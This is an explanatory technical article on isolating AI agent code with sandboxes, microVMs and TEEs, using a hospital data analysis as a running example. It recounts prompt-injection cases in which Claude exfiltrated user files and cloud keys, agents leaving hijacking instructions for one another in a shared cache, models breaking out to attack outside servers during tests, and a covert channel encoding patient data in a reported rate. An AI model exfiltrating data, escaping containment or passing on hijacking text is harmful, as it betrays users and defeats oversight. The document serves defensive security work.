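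At first, Cowork's whole agent ran inside the virtual machine. If the machine failed to start, the agent couldn't help the user fix the problem, so Anthropic moved the agent's control program to the host and left only code execution inside. The engineers say this barely affected security, because the virtual machine still limits what the code can reach. However, a program on the host now processes whatever the confined code prints, so a flaw in that program could weaken the isolation.

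The cloud version of Codex first installs the packages a project needs, with network access and any passwords the user has supplied. Before the agent starts, it removes the passwords and, by default, disconnects the network.

Agent Sandbox creates and manages sandboxes but leaves isolation to gVisor or Kata. Kubernetes' *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)*, an example policy from the project, rejects sandboxes with dangerous settings. It requires gVisor to protect against container escapes. It also blocks access to the host's network, through which agent code could reach the cloud's metadata server, a common source of access keys. Sandboxes cannot mount host folders or hold the tokens that programs use to log in to Kubernetes.

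### Does any major platform run agent code in a TEE?

None of the boundaries in the table is a TEE. Some large platforms may still use one, since companies don't publish every detail of their infrastructure. A platform could run its language model on a confidential GPU and the agent's scripts in an ordinary container, so "confidential AI" doesn't necessarily mean that the agent's code runs in a TEE.

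Phala, a smaller company, describes its own platform as running agents inside a TEE, hidden even from the cloud provider. Red Hat offers both a version of Agent Sandbox for AI-generated code and attestation software for confidential workloads, but that doesn't show that customers combine them. In *AgenTEE*, Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2026) propose a research system for running agents confidentially on edge devices, which are close to the user instead of in a data centre.

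Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18% of organisations used confidential computing in production and 57% were testing it. These figures cover many uses besides agents. Forough and colleagues conclude that no widely established framework yet protects production agents end to end.

One likely reason is that the platform operator chooses the boundary. For claude.ai, Anthropic wanted to protect its own infrastructure and keep tenants apart, and gVisor helps with both. A TEE would mainly protect customers from Anthropic and its suppliers, so operators have less reason to add one until customers such as the hospital ask.

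### Permitted channels

An agent that cannot receive files or return results is useless, so every boundary leaves some channels open by design. These channels can carry stolen data even if the boundary works perfectly.

#### An allowed network service

Cowork's virtual machine was allowed to contact `api.anthropic.com` because the product needs Anthropic's service. An outside report showed how an attacker could exploit this. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key for the service. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account. The network proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on its list.

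Anthropic's engineers now suggest treating each entry on the list as a "capability grant", which gives the agent every function the destination offers. They had previously thought of the list as a set of safe destinations. Their fix was a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts requests to the service only if they carry that machine's own session token. The proxy has to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot tell Cowork's requests from those of other programs. Code that gained root in the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the proxy.

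Neither a perfect container nor a perfect enclave would have stopped the upload. The upload broke none of the container's rules, and an enclave would have hidden the files from the host but still sent them to the attacker over an encrypted connection.

The hospital's connection to the language model is a similar channel. If the model runs on another company's servers, any row of the patient file that the script prints leaves the boundary, even without an attack.

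#### Mounted credentials

In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt with instructions to send out the employee's cloud access keys. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the user, defences in the model had little to detect. Anthropic's engineers concluded that only limits on files and network connections would have helped.

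Mounting a folder read-only doesn't protect the keys in it, because stealing a key only requires reading it. Anthropic's deployment guide warns that project folders often contain passwords in files such as `.env`, and suggests copying only the source files the agent needs.

Another remedy is to give the agent a placeholder instead of the real key. Willison describes how Deno Sandbox, a hosted service, does this. A proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real key, but only in requests to the approved service. The script can't steal the key this way, but it can still use it for anything the service allows. If the key gave access to the hospital's whole database, the script could request every record.

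A TEE protects a key from the host. It doesn't protect the key from a script that has permission to read it.

#### Files that trusted programs read later

Agent code may write a harmless-looking file that a program outside the boundary later trusts. Many development tools run commands from configuration files, for example when a developer opens a project. If the agent can edit such a file, the tool may run the agent's commands with the developer's full rights, without the agent having to break out of its sandbox.

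Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks on Claude Code that took effect before a user had agreed to trust a folder. In the simplest case, Claude Code read a project's settings at startup and ran a command from them before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic now delays this step until the user has answered. OpenAI makes the `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders read-only for Codex, even in projects it can edit.

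The hospital could face the same problem with its results. If the script returns a spreadsheet, a formula in it might run when an employee opens the file. An enclave could sign the spreadsheet to prove where it came from, but the signature wouldn't remove the formula. Returning a single number in a fixed format is safer.

### Matthew Green on whether sandboxing suffices

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the open internet and broke into outside companies' servers during cybersecurity tests in 2026, according to Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026). In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, suggests that these incidents may be only a small part of a larger problem, though he says he is mostly assessing other people's arguments.

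In a passage that Willison quotes, Green describes agents in separate sandboxes that had left instructions for one another in a shared package cache. The instructions changed what the recipients did. Green sees in this the two halves of a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine. One half is text that hijacks an agent, and the other is an agent that passes the text on. The same could happen between different people's personal agents through email, Slack or shared documents.

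This argument is strong because it doesn't require any sandbox to fail, but it is still a prediction about deployed agents. Green notes that OpenAI researchers have shown that self-replicating prompt injections exist, but says nobody has seen one in the wild.

Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison also quotes, puts more of the blame on the sandboxes. He believes that an openly available model from 2025 could have escaped this way with suitable tools. He thinks people are surprised only because they assume OpenAI's sandboxes are sounder than they are. Both views can be right, because better sandboxes might have prevented the break-ins but would not block messages through a service that the agents share on purpose. An operator can give each sandbox its own package cache, but an agent that handles someone's email has to read what other people's agents send.

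### NVIDIA's mandatory and recommended controls

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists controls from the company's AI red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. The team considers three of the controls mandatory.

| Control | Status | Channel or risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Allow network connections only to known-good places | Mandatory | Uploads to strangers; remote control of the sandbox |
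| Block writing outside the project folder | Mandatory | Files that the host runs automatically, such as shell startup files |
| Block writing to agent configuration files anywhere | Mandatory | Settings that start commands outside the sandbox |
| Block reading outside the project folder | Recommended | Credentials and private files elsewhere on the disk |
| Sandbox the whole code editor and everything it starts | Recommended | Tool scripts that would otherwise run with the user's rights |
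| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | Flaws in the host kernel |
| Ask for approval every time an action breaks the rules | Recommended | Reuse of an old approval for a new purpose |
| Supply secrets without showing them to the agent | Recommended | Mounted credentials |
| Clear out or replace sandboxes regularly | Recommended | Secrets and code left over from earlier work |

The operating system should enforce these limits, because an application can check a command before starting it but cannot control what the new process does. Willison gives an example from Snowflake's Cortex agent, which treated the `cat` command as safe and overlooked other commands nested inside it. An operating-system sandbox would apply to those commands too.

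All three mandatory controls concern permitted channels, while a separate kernel is only recommended. Those priorities make sense for a developer's laptop, where stealing a password is usually easier than exploiting the kernel. A cloud operator with many tenants should also require a separate kernel. The example policy for Agent Sandbox does this by requiring gVisor.

The network rule would not have stopped the Cowork upload, because Anthropic's service was an approved destination. Operators also have to restrict what the agent can do on an approved service and whose account it uses. NVIDIA leaves it to the user to deal with false or manipulated results, so its controls would not protect the hospital from a wrong readmission rate.

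### The hospital's analysis under three threat models

Podala Narasimha argues that serious harm usually requires an agent session to combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to communicate with outsiders or change something. Removing any one of the three limits the damage. He reports no measurements, but the rule is useful for the hospital.

The script needs only a patient number, an admission date and a discharge date to count patients who return within a month. Before uploading the file, the hospital can delete names, diagnoses and free-text notes and replace the real patient numbers with random ones. This removes the planted note and makes a leak less harmful. The hospital still needs an isolation boundary, because the downloaded statistics library is untrusted and dates alone may identify some patients.

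#### The cloud is trusted and the script is not

If the hospital trusts the cloud operator and the agent operator, it should choose a microVM or gVisor. The agent operator can follow Codex's two phases by first installing the library with network access but no patient records, then disconnecting the network, mounting the patient file read-only and running the script. The sandbox should hold no access keys and return only the result. If the agent needs error messages, its model should run on servers that the hospital also trusts.

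The sandbox adds little overhead, because the script opens one file and then mostly calculates. The operator also has to prepare the sandbox image and collect logs from inside it, because security software on the host may not detect what happens there. Cowork's business customers ran into this problem. Anthropic exports the logs afterwards, which doesn't provide live monitoring.

The script might still escape. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes the security company Trail of Bits, which found that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too much attack surface to contain an agent skilled at hacking. Anthropic's experience was better. The hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp held in its products, although its own proxy failed. Ordinary product use is a weaker test than a deliberate attack, so the operator should remove every virtual device the script doesn't need. Administrators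 at the cloud operator can still read the records, a risk the hospital has accepted.

#### The script is reviewed and the cloud is not trusted

In this case the hospital should use a confidential virtual machine, or a small SGX enclave if the script is rewritten as a short compiled program. The agent develops the script on invented records. An expert reviews the finished version, and the agent operator builds it into the measured software. The hospital checks the attestation quote before releasing its key. Confidential containers follow this pattern within Kubernetes, and the Confidential Computing Consortium presents them as a way to protect AI workloads without rebuilding infrastructure.

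The processor adds little overhead, so the main burden is the expert's time. Each correction to the script requires another review and a new measurement, and as with Ryoan, the agent cannot repair a script that fails on the real records. This may be acceptable for a report the hospital runs every month, but for a question it asks once, writing the script by hand could take less work.

The expert may overlook an error, and the cloud operator can still stop the analysis, watch memory accesses or attack the hardware physically.

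#### Neither the cloud nor the script is trusted

Here the hospital needs a sandbox inside a confidential virtual machine, and the attestation evidence must cover both the sandbox and its rules. The script should have no network connection. A separate, reviewed program in the guest should check the script's output and encrypt it for the hospital.

This arrangement has the most overhead. The hospital has to accept a slowdown like Omega's, review the sandbox, keep a list of approved measurements and write the output rules. If the model sees real records, it must also run on a confidential GPU.

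Even a strict output rule leaves a small channel. A rate between 0.0% and 100.0% with one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, so each answer can carry up to

`log₂ 1001 ≈ 10 bits`

A malicious script could report a false rate that encodes a fact about one patient, and if the hospital published the rate, anyone who knew the code could read that fact. At about 10 bits per answer, 100 answers could carry about 1,000 bits, or roughly 125 characters of text. Rounding to a whole percentage lowers the limit to about 6.7 bits per answer, and allowing only one run prevents the script from sending more in later answers. The hospital should also compare the rate with earlier years, since a false rate may stand out.

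The script can also signal to the cloud operator through its timing and memory accesses, which the output rule does not cover. The operator can also attack the memory hardware. If the hospital cannot accept these risks, it should run the analysis on its own server. It then has to pay for the machine and the staff to maintain it, but it no longer needs a TEE to protect against the cloud operator. A microVM or gVisor can contain the script.
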